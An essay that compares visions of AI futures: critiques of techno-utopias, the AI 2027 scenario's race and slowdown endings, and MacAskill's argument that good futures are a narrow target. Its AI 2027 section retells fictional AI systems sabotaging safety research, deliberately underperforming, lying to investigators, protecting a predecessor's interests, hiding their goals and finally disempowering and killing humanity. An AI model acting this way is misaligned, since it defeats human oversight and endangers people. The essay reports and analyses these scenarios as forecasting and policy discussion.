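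In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the label lumps together people who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI that could save them is delayed. An effective altruist can also fear AI without wanting to enhance anyone. But Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would startle an outsider, such as that human minds aren't special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise agree on much that a medieval peasant would notice.

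Torres replies that these rivals have common origins, an argument made in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. DAIR also quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That similarity matters a lot to the question of who appears in an imagined future, but much less to deciding what to do about AI next year, because one side wants to ban what the other wants to speed up.

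Another objection is that descent from eugenics doesn't make an idea eugenic. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, but using correlation doesn't make a cancer study eugenic. Transhumanism's ancestry is also mixed. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (Thomas, 2025) lists the socialist scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal among its forerunners.

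Prejudice in a movement's past is a reason to check whether it survives, and Thomas gives an example of a living writer who seems to share it. By his account, the transhumanist Elise Bohan expects AI to take most jobs, thinks most people aren't intelligent enough to decide what to do with their lives, and proposes better drugs and virtual worlds for them. If he has read her fairly, this is the kind of attitude Gebru and Torres describe. But this is a critic's account of a single author. Showing that such attitudes are widespread would require surveying people who build AI or studying a large sample of their writing.

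### From a picture to the world

Leaving a group out of a picture of the future leads to the group's disappearance from the world only if somebody acts on the picture. Investors could fund it, engineers could design products only for the people in it, or governments could turn it into law.

Rich investors like some of these utopias. Thomas notes that Elon Musk called William MacAskill's longtermist book a close match for his philosophy, and that Andreessen wrote a techno-optimist manifesto. But AI could also be enormously profitable, so they might have invested anyway. Bielskyte herself suspects that talk of humanity spreading to other planets is a "smokescreen", and that Musk's more immediate goal is to mine asteroids. If she is right, the utopia helps him avoid criticism but doesn't determine where the money goes, so a more inclusive utopia wouldn't redirect it.

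The evidence about design is better. Cave and Dihal repeat a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. When he asked why his team was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English but not African American English, his boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market". That anecdote is second-hand, but researchers have also measured how well commercial products work for different groups. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached about 35% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 1% for lighter-skinned men. When researchers later retested the programs, errors for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply.

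Both cases suggest that products can fail people whom their designers didn't think about, and the retest shows that companies can fix the problem once somebody points it out. But neither case involved a utopia, and Siri's designers had a customer in mind rather than a future society.

Cave and Dihal also expect images of White AI to affect who enters the field, and predicted in a University of Cambridge announcement that these images would make it harder for people of colour to advance. They speculated that people might defer more to automated decisions if they thought of the machine as White and the person affected wasn't White. They measured neither effect. In *More than Skin Deep*, a reply to their paper, Park (2021) argues that more diverse hiring wouldn't be enough, because racial framing involves more than who gets the role.

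The strongest evidence about policy comes from history. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany, as Bielskyte notes, targeted disabled people early in its programme of mass murder. These governments acted on a picture of an improved population. Nobody seems to have traced such a law to an AI utopia yet.

A group can also become rarer without anyone imagining a utopia. Since 2004, Denmark has offered every pregnant woman screening for Down's syndrome, and more than nine in ten of those who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. The test is optional, and officials presented the policy as a way to give women information. Some people see this as ordinary freedom, and others see it as gradual eugenics. Either way, anyone worried about such a decline would learn more from the screening programme than from science fiction.

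### Protopia

Bielskyte calls her alternative "protopia", a word she took from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Kelly uses it for a world that gets slightly better each year because technology solves a few more problems than it creates. His protopia has no perfect end state, but he doesn't specify who decides what counts as better. Bielskyte focuses on that question. She wants people to imagine futures in which marginalised groups lead and restoring soil and oceans takes priority over settling space.

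She asks designers to work *with* people and never merely *for* them. Suppose a company's speech software keeps failing for people who stammer. Engineers designing for them might guess that the software should finish their sentences, then test this on volunteers. If people who stammer helped run the project, they might say at the start that they hate having their sentences finished and would rather the software waited.

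Bielskyte wants the most affected groups to hold key leadership positions, rather than be represented by one token member. She also warns against "predatory inclusion", in which a company uses talented members of a group to sell that group something harmful. Her example is a cryptocurrency commercial by the director Spike Lee that featured Black, brown and queer performers. She says some of the performers may have benefited, but their communities lost out.

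Designing with the people affected doesn't settle whose view should count for more when they disagree. Deaf adults and the hearing parents of a deaf baby, for example, may want very different things from the makers of cochlear implants. This approach is also hard to apply on a large scale. A company can put a few people who stammer in charge of a speech app, but a superintelligence would affect everyone on Earth.

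Salon's introduction to the interview claims that every utopia excludes somebody, and gives the example of a Christian heaven, which wouldn't be heaven if it included atheists. Bielskyte's future beyond racism would presumably exclude racists. But a racist can change his mind and live in that future, whereas a wheelchair user may have no way to qualify for a utopia that excludes disabled people.

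Brennan raises a more practical problem for critics of technological utopias. Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" but has given few details of the society that would result. Many disabled people depend on ventilators and premature babies depend on intensive care, and Brennan argues that ending economic growth and all attempts to control nature would kill many of them. Bielskyte doesn't propose ending either in the interview, so the objection applies more to Torres than to her, though any future that includes disabled people would still need people to make and repair ventilators.

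### Up wing and down wing

Thomas describes these disputes using an axis between "up" and "down". The futurist F.M. Esfandiary introduced the up wing in *Upwingers* (1973). He complained that both left and right tried only to improve life within humanity's basic limits, while up-wingers accepted no limit as permanent. He later changed his name to FM-2030, hoping to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030, but he died in 2000.

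Two transhumanists, Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska, later proposed up and down as the new poles of politics. The up wing favours bold experiments with technology, and the down wing favours precaution and care for the environment. Thomas, following Daniel Zimmer, traces both to cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves. Up-wingers concluded that life is a kind of information processing, so a mind might leave its body and run on a computer, while down-wingers concluded that every living thing depends on many others, so nobody can live independently of others.

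Thomas sides with the down wing. He thinks three habits of up-wing politics, which he calls hierarchy, exit and scale, each give people a reason to disregard others. Hierarchy means ranking people by intelligence. Exit means that the rich plan to escape in rockets and bunkers and leave everyone else with the damage. His example of scale is Nick Bostrom's claim that every second of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies wastes 10²⁹ potential lives, a number that makes almost any injustice to people alive today look trivial by comparison.

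An up/down axis could easily become another version of the two-way framing. Thomas sees this danger and ends by advising down-wingers to reject up and down as the poles of the future, because nobody has to choose between technological progress and giving up technology. He would keep the axis only as one tool among several, alongside the usual questions about power, justice and equality.

This avoids the two-way framing in principle, but most of Thomas's article credits the down wing with wisdom and a more accurate view of the world, and blames the up wing for a long list of errors. Someone who relies on a ventilator and wants both better ventilators and strict rules on AI would fit neither wing. Thomas admits that down-wing theorists are often better at describing problems than at proposing what to do, so he offers little of a third option.

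### Survival first

All of these futures depend on people surviving. Ćirković (2026) makes this point in *The penalty of Adams*, a polemical review of Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*. Becker attacks the study of existential risk, along with space settlement and much else that is popular in Silicon Valley. Ćirković replies that no future, "bright or grim", is possible unless people manage existential risks successfully. Although he is answering Becker, his point also applies to Bielskyte, because a community must survive to lead a design team.

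Still, the need to survive doesn't mean questions about inclusion can wait. A city that builds a flood wall has to decide which districts it will protect. If the planners forget a district, the city may survive the flood while the people in that district drown.

Ćirković also argues against Kirsch's "third way", a humanism that would keep humanity roughly as it is. He thinks it is unstable and that the only real alternatives are transhumanism and antihumanism. This is another choice between two options, and it follows largely from his definition of transhumanism, which covers any thought or action that assumes people can use knowledge to improve the human condition. By that standard, Bielskyte is a transhumanist, as is anyone who supports vaccines or wheelchair ramps. His conclusion therefore can't help anyone choose between her future and Andreessen's.

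He does give a reason, perhaps unintentionally, why people who care only about survival should want more cultures involved. He thinks a society that adopted an extreme antihuman ideology today would collapse and serve as a warning to the others. But he fears that cultures are becoming more alike, which could eventually let one destructive ideology spread everywhere. He hopes settling space would preserve some variety. Communities that already live differently on Earth could provide some of the same protection much sooner, if other people's plans leave room for them.

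## AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* is probably the most widely read AI scenario with two outcomes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it with the AI Futures Project in April 2025. They wrote it as an almost month-by-month story, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has a single storyline until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using a dangerous AI system and the reader picks the result. If the committee carries on, an AI kills everyone in 2030. If it slows down, people cure many diseases, end poverty and start to settle the solar system.

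### The story up to the vote

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, so that each system helps build the next. The table shows how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it would without AI. At 50 times the normal speed, it makes about a year of progress every week.

| Date in the story | System | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5× |
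| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4× |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50× |

Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by the autumn China's leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at hard tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but when answers are hard to check, it rewards those that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up driven to push research forward, treats its other instructions as a nuisance, and secretly sabotages some of the company's safety work. The sabotage comes to light because copies of Agent-4 do some of that work better when random noise disturbs them, which suggests that the undisturbed copies were deliberately doing it badly.

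Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and federal officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could give China the lead. By now 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, Congress has issued subpoenas, and European leaders are holding summits to demand a pause, but none of these groups has a vote on the committee.

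### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives excellent advice and is very good at office politics, so officials trust it with more and more. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

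People lose their jobs in 2028, but Agent-5 manages the change so well that they are happy to leave them. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange for a single successor to replace them, which the two governments believe is a peace deal. Humans now know they are obsolete. Some still go through the motions of managing and governing, while others live on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 this successor finds that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, and kills them with biological weapons.

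The AI kills people late in the story. Humans probably have their last real chance of keeping control in December 2027, so they spend about two and a half years disempowered but mostly comfortable before they die. This resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it happens much faster, and their account doesn't require any AI to want power. If the AI had left people some land, this would have been erasure without extinction.

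### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, partly because of public pressure. OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from sharing memories and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. The researchers use what they learn from it to build successors that have the goals they intended.

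To stay ahead of China, the President shuts down the AI projects of five rival American companies and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. By April 2028 it controls a superintelligence. The Chinese system is misaligned and secretly betrays its government in a deal with the American system. The Vice President wins the November election. Within a few years AI and robots are on course to do almost all the work, everyone has enough to live on, and countries are joining a world government that the United States obviously controls.

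### Are both futures technocratic?

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenBrain's leaders, officials and the President, then the AI systems | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the President |
| Who is consulted | OpenBrain's own researchers, then Agent-5 | Outside safety researchers, then the Safer systems |
| What ordinary people do | Object, lose their jobs, live on a basic income, die | Protest, vote, lose their jobs, live on a basic income |

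The race ending is technocratic only at first. In 2027 a few executives and officials make the important decisions against most people's wishes. After that, the experts lose control along with everyone else.

The slowdown ending fits the description better. The Vice President tells voters that the committee consists of national security experts and "technocrats" who understand the AI. His opponent wants Congress to control the AI, but he answers that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this. The committee discusses whether the AI should balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but its members mostly try to avoid answering.

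Ordinary people still have some influence. They help swing the vote in October 2027, and the committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair by giving both parties the same access to the AI. But when Americans vote, the superintelligence has already existed for seven months, and they can directly choose only one of the people who control it. About 96% of the world's population can't vote in that election.

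The AI Futures Project leaves open who rules in the end. It argues that the arrangement can't last, because people would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand it back. The committee would then have to give it up or use the AI to end democracy. Congress might gain control if some committee members blew the whistle on others, and power might then spread to the public. Or the committee might keep power, since it has superhuman advice on how to do so. The committee would probably know by 2030 which had happened, even if nobody else did.

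Both endings are technocratic in the years that matter most, but the slowdown ending may not remain technocratic. A summary of the scenario, also from the AI Futures Project, more bluntly labels the slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover".

### What the endings are for

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they were trying to predict, not to recommend. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. Then they went back to the vote and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from there. The AI Futures Project wrote in a note that this second ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

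The AI 2027 team does not recommend the slowdown ending either. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they reject many of the other choices in that ending and say it makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers could fix the AI. They have since called the committee's extreme concentration of power undesirable. Even if AI never takes over, members of the team put the chance that a company's chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%.

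*AI 2027* does not claim that its two endings are the only possible futures. Its team explored many other branches and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. Other forecasters have used wider sets of outcomes from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, for example, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary by whether progress speeds up or levels off and whether one developer dominates.

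*AI 2027* has only two endings partly because it branches so late. By October 2027, OpenBrain already has a superhuman AI working against it and a rival two months behind. Earlier, the President decides not to nationalise the company, and Chinese proposals for an arms-control treaty make no progress. If the story had branched at either point, more people might have had a say in the outcome.

### The plan they prefer

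The team at the AI Futures Project published its preferred scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Subtitled *Plan A*, it is explicitly a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the scenario as a wish list and a positive vision in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The plan depends on a slowdown that each country can verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret. They would publish everything except the "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could check their work. The extra decade would give researchers time to make AI safe and governments time to spread power more widely.

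This third future is better for anyone worried about a secret committee, but it would still transform ordinary life. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. World output would grow about 200-fold during that decade, or roughly 70% a year, and a "Citizen's Dividend" would let average wealth keep pace. Most people would live on that dividend, and their ability to defend it would depend on how well the plan spread political power.

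One reader of the announcement thought the plan assumed that by 2028 American leaders would come to see AI as the safety community does, and he doubted they would. He also asked why a government that feared AI companies that much wouldn't take them over. He argued that a takeover would be popular and that there are legal precedents for it. A takeover could also return control of the technology to a few officials.

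### How the forecast is holding up

The team thinks events are moving more slowly than in the story. In the race ending, AI beats the best human programmers at AI research in March 2027 and everyone at everything by December. At publication, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. One member, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the programming milestone.

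Around the start of 2026, they pushed these dates later. They now expected AI to program on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

By July 2026 they seem to have become less relaxed. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence was probably only a few years away, and *AI 2040* assumes it would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't intervene. Alexander credits the 2025 scenario with predicting the rapid rise of AI coding agents in early 2026, though he is judging his own team's work.

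A delay of a few years doesn't show that the two endings are wrong, but it affects who decides, because legislatures and treaty negotiators can do much more in five years than in the few weeks between the leak and the vote.

### Do such stories narrow the choice?

Even an accurate story could do harm if it made governments overlook good options. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, studied this risk through "imaginaries", pictures of the future that a group shares and that guide what it builds and regulates. They compared one text from each of three groups:

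- **People worried about extinction:** *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity.
- **Accelerationists:** Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto.
- **Critics of present harms:** the research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute.

They examine each text's vision of the future and its views on the social order and whose values count, on the role of science and technology, and on how far people can still change course. The top priority is survival in MIRI's text, growth in Andreessen's, and justice for marginalised communities in DAIR's.

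Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the path of technology as largely fixed, and that this narrows the policies people consider. The first group pushes for centralised control, the second rejects regulation, and some of the third think AI's harms are too fundamental for reform to help. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer practical regulation that doesn't depend on any of these predictions.

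Their own reading of the texts partly contradicts this. MIRI wants an international "off switch", which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI. DAIR, by their account, thinks communities can reshape a technology or refuse it. And three texts can show what their writers recommend, but finding out what governments then failed to consider would require studying the governments.

*AI 2027* wasn't one of the three texts, but it is a useful test of their claim. When China wants a mutual slowdown in December 2027, the diplomats consider doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the countries' projects, or setting up an international regulator. The story considers a fairly wide range of actions but a much narrower range of decision-makers. All five options are choices for governments, nobody proposes a referendum, and trade unions don't appear in the negotiations.

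### Prophecy and power

Other critics question what kind of claim these warnings are. An analysis from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, treats AI warnings as apocalyptic prophecy. The magazine *Noema* has published the claim that talk of superintelligence is a strategy for power.

Journalists have used religious language about *AI 2027*. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced Kokotajlo by asking whether humans would merge with "some kind of machine god" or be killed by their own creation. Douthat also presents two outcomes, but the framing is his own, and neither outcome matches the slowdown ending.

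The story is also somewhat like a prophecy. It has a date and a final reckoning, and in the race ending people laugh at the safety researchers shortly before events prove the researchers right. But the AI 2027 team published their uncertainty, changed their dates and paid people to disagree with them, as forecasters should.

The argument about power seems stronger. If a technology could kill everyone and only a few people understand it, those people can easily claim they should be in charge. Something like this happens in the story. After the leak, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that superhuman AI is inevitable and that America must build it first. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gains most of its rivals' computing power.

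Kokotajlo and his colleagues are harder to accuse of wanting this. They depict insiders who fantasise about taking over the world, and they ask companies to be more open. But a company they distrust could still quote their forecast as a reason to hurry.

### Two endings could still be right

A story that resembles a prophecy can still come true. A surgeon who earns money from operations has a reason to overstate a patient's illness, so it makes sense to get a second opinion, but the surgeon's incentive doesn't determine whether the patient has a tumour. Likewise, Kokotajlo's career and OpenAI's profits are reasons to check their claims, but neither shows when superintelligence will arrive or whether anyone could control it.

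A choice between two outcomes can also be accurate. If somebody builds a superintelligence, either people keep the ability to correct it and switch it off, or they lose that ability for good. They may have partial control for a long time, but a small risk adds up if it never goes away. If people had a 1% chance each year of losing control permanently, their chance of still having it after a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance would be much higher if the yearly risk fell as they learned.

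This is a good defence of *AI 2027*, but it doesn't show that the choice is between utopia and dystopia. Control could stay with a dictator, a committee, an elected parliament or a wide range of institutions, and life would be very different under each. Another defence of the two-way framing is that only a narrow range of values would lead to a good future. The argument from control also assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption and expect AI to spread slowly, like other technologies.

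### What evidence would decide

The most important test is whether automating research speeds up progress as much as the story requires. If AI did nearly all the work at a leading company, but slow experiments and limited computing power meant progress was only two or three times faster, there would be no sudden moment for a committee to control. A 50-fold speed-up would make a late, rushed decision by a few people much more likely.

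It also matters whether people can follow what the most capable systems are thinking. In the main storyline, Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read. The AI Futures Project says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to spot and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Engineers could then catch problems early and fix them one at a time. It would be a bad sign if systems passed every test and later turned out to have been hiding their goals.

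A story like AI 2027 could be accurate and still narrow political choices, so evidence about AI can't settle whether it does. Researchers could test this by comparing what legislators proposed before and after hearing such forecasts. They could also show one group of officials a scenario with two endings and a similar group a scenario with ten, then ask each group to list its options. If the officials who saw two endings suggested fewer policies, or gave fewer people a role in them, Oldenburg and Papyshev would have much better support for their claim.

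## The argument that good futures are a narrow target

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that even a future as pleasant as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* could miss most of the value it might have had. If they are right, the middling futures that the two-way framing leaves out may be worth much less than they seem.

The argument comes from *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from Forethought, a research centre for AI strategy. In it, MacAskill separates surviving from flourishing. Surviving is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the value we should expect the future to have if we survive, as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve. Multiplying them gives the expected value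 of the future:

Expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

MacAskill illustrates this by putting survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, which is close to his own views. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Certain survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points, while perfect flourishing would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. He doesn't conclude that flourishing deserves 36 times the effort, because it may be much harder to improve.

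### How a pleasant future could fall short

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends the low figure for flourishing. On its scale, extinction without a worthwhile successor scores 0, and the best feasible future, which is better than all but about one in 10,000 possible futures, scores 1. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it scores above 0.9. Scores between 0 and 1 are based on comparisons with gambles. For example, a future scores below 0.5 if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

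The argument's test case is "common-sense utopia", a future in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it. They are all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or digital being suffers.

This society could still make enormous mistakes that its citizens never notice. They might run billions of conscious programs, treat them kindly, and delete each one when it finishes its job. If death is bad for a program too, they would be killing on a vast scale. They might also be wrong about wellbeing. If only conscious experience matters, they should have spent their resources on "happiness machines", which feel bliss and do nothing else. But a universe of these machines would waste nearly all its potential if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. Common-sense utopia may also be too small, since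 a galaxy of good lives could contain billions of times as much value as one solar system.

History gives this some support. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and even the victims often didn't see them as wrong.

The examples show that no single future would be good according to every moral theory, but that doesn't mean few futures would be good according to the correct one. Someone who wants people to live as they like, and doesn't much mind how, could conclude from the example of happiness machines only that nobody should be forced to become one.

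### Multiplying or averaging

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model of why one flaw could matter so much. In it, the value of a future depends on five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0% and 100%. If the scores are multiplied together, one low score makes the overall value low, whereas if they are averaged, high scores can make up for it.

| Scores on the five factors | Multiplied | Averaged |
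|---|---|---|
| All 90% | 59% | 90% |
| All 70% | 17% | 70% |
| All 50% | 3% | 50% |
| Four at 90%, one at 5% | 3% | 73% |

These totals are shares of a perfect score, which nobody could realistically expect. In the essay's version, each score is an independent random number, and even the best future in a thousand totals only about 48%. Relative to that future, five scores of 70% are worth about 35% and five scores of 50% about 7%. These values are roughly double the figures in the table, but neither future is mostly great.

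With the same random scores, the share of futures that count as mostly great depends heavily on how the scores are combined. A future counts as mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one in a thousand. About 1.5% of futures qualify when the scores are multiplied, compared with about 69% when they are averaged.

The result also depends on the assumption that the scores are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the expected product would be about 17% instead of 3%.

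The model also doesn't determine how many factors there are. Ten factors at 70% multiply to about 3%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth practically nothing compared with the best. It also objects that the model can't represent futures worse than extinction, since the lowest possible score is zero. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix this, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

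Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication by describing a person whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain. They think her wellbeing may be closer to that of an average person than to that of someone with no such problem. That seems plausible, but few people would say her life was worth 3% of what it could have been. Some factors clearly multiply. Total happiness is the number of people times their average happiness, so it is zero if there are no people. Music and friendship seem more like goods that add up, because a life with only one of them still has a lot of value. The value of a whole future probably involves both kinds, so neither column of the table is reliable on its own.

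### Which moral views make the target narrow

The essay's more general argument doesn't depend on the five factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few likely futures come close to the best one, and "easygoing" if many do. They consider only views that can rank any two futures, or any two gambles between futures.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, people would also have to use the galaxies in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to be far better than all the rest. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least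 twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is thin evidence about the best use of a galaxy, but scale alone makes good futures a narrow target on a linear view.

Other views hold that value has an upper limit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. A tiny stretch of a curve is almost a straight line, so in practice this view is close to linear.

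An easygoing view therefore needs a low ceiling on the value that humanity itself adds. Even then, it matters how the view combines good things with bad ones. Take the function

v(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

which never goes above 1 or below −1. Compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and nothing bad.

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
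| Separate: v(good) + v(−bad) | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Joint: v(good − bad) | v(9) = 0.90 | 0.83 |

On the separate method, 1 unit of bad outweighs 5 extra units of good, because the good is already near its ceiling. Suppose one star system of common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and one star system of misery gets at least halfway to an equally distant floor. Then a civilisation that filled all 10²² reachable stars with happiness, except for one star's worth of misery, would fail to be mostly great, so this view is also fussy, but about suffering.

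The joint method is easygoing, but it has an odd result too. If the happiness and misery in millions of galaxies exactly cancelled out, adding one solar system of common-sense utopia would make the whole mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is implausible enough to make easygoing views unlikely.

Someone could avoid both results by caring about proportions, for example by judging a world by its average welfare. One sufferer among 10²² happy people barely lowers the average, and one happy solar system barely raises it in a universe that is half misery. But averaging has a well-known flaw. If everyone in a world suffered horribly, adding people who suffered slightly less would count as an improvement. Every formula seems to have some implausible implication, so the flaws of the joint method are weaker evidence against easygoing views than they first appear.

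An easygoing person can also reject a linear view of value because of what it implies. As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on a view with a low ceiling. On the linear view, a one-in-5,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is then better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people will be surer that this is wrong than they are of any theory about the value of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such comparisons seem bizarre, and add that a person could hope for the gamble to happen and still think it wrong to take.

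Someone unsure which view is right might average them. With one-third confidence in the linear view and two-thirds in views with a low ceiling, common-sense utopia scores 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because its results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The method implies that they should then have given the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill think better methods give linear views more influence, but they call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusion.

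### A narrow target is not a choice of two

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that even if only a few futures are very good, the rest are not all equally bad. They criticise Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to benefit the long-term future should care only about reducing existential risk. The principle would make sense if nearly every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless. But values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become permanent this century, and some versions of each would be much better than others.

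A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow, as a commenter cautions in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Our own world without its pain might be worth only that fraction.

People might also hit a narrow target by aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to building aeroplanes, which are common because engineers set out to make them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Arguments of this kind led him to raise his estimate to about 10%, and after further analysis he lowered it to between 5% and 10%. A tenfold change in one person's estimate suggests that nobody should rely heavily on the number. MacAskill has said that even Forethought's staff disagree about whether the whole perspective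 is mistaken.

People who agree on moral questions today may still want different futures. Somebody who values only pleasure and somebody who values achievement can both support hospitals, because health helps with either. Once everyone is healthy, they will want different things. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a mostly great future is trade and compromise between people who still disagree.

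### Comfortable but powerless

The dwindling population in the first section is comfortable and healthy but has no say in anything important. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, which would give that future a value near zero. But in a footnote he and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) also recognises that AI systems that took power would probably build a growing civilisation. Anyone who calls their takeover bad in the long run must therefore judge that this civilisation would be worse than one under human control.

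The value of the dwindling future depends heavily on the moral view. In the last two rows of the table, having a say is one of five factors, and it scores 5% while the other four score 90%.

| What makes a future good | How good is a comfortable but powerless humanity? |
|---|---|
| Value that grows with resources | It depends almost entirely on what the machines do with the galaxies |
| Value with a low ceiling, with good and bad counted separately | Good only if the machines cause almost no suffering anywhere |
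| People who are happy and live as they choose | Good |
| People who are happy and govern themselves | Seriously flawed |
| Five factors, multiplied | 3% |
| Five factors, averaged | 73% |

The third row is awkward for anyone who finds common-sense utopia appealing. The description of that utopia includes happiness, personal freedom and peace, but not voting or self-government. A comfortable population cared for by machines could fit nearly all of it.

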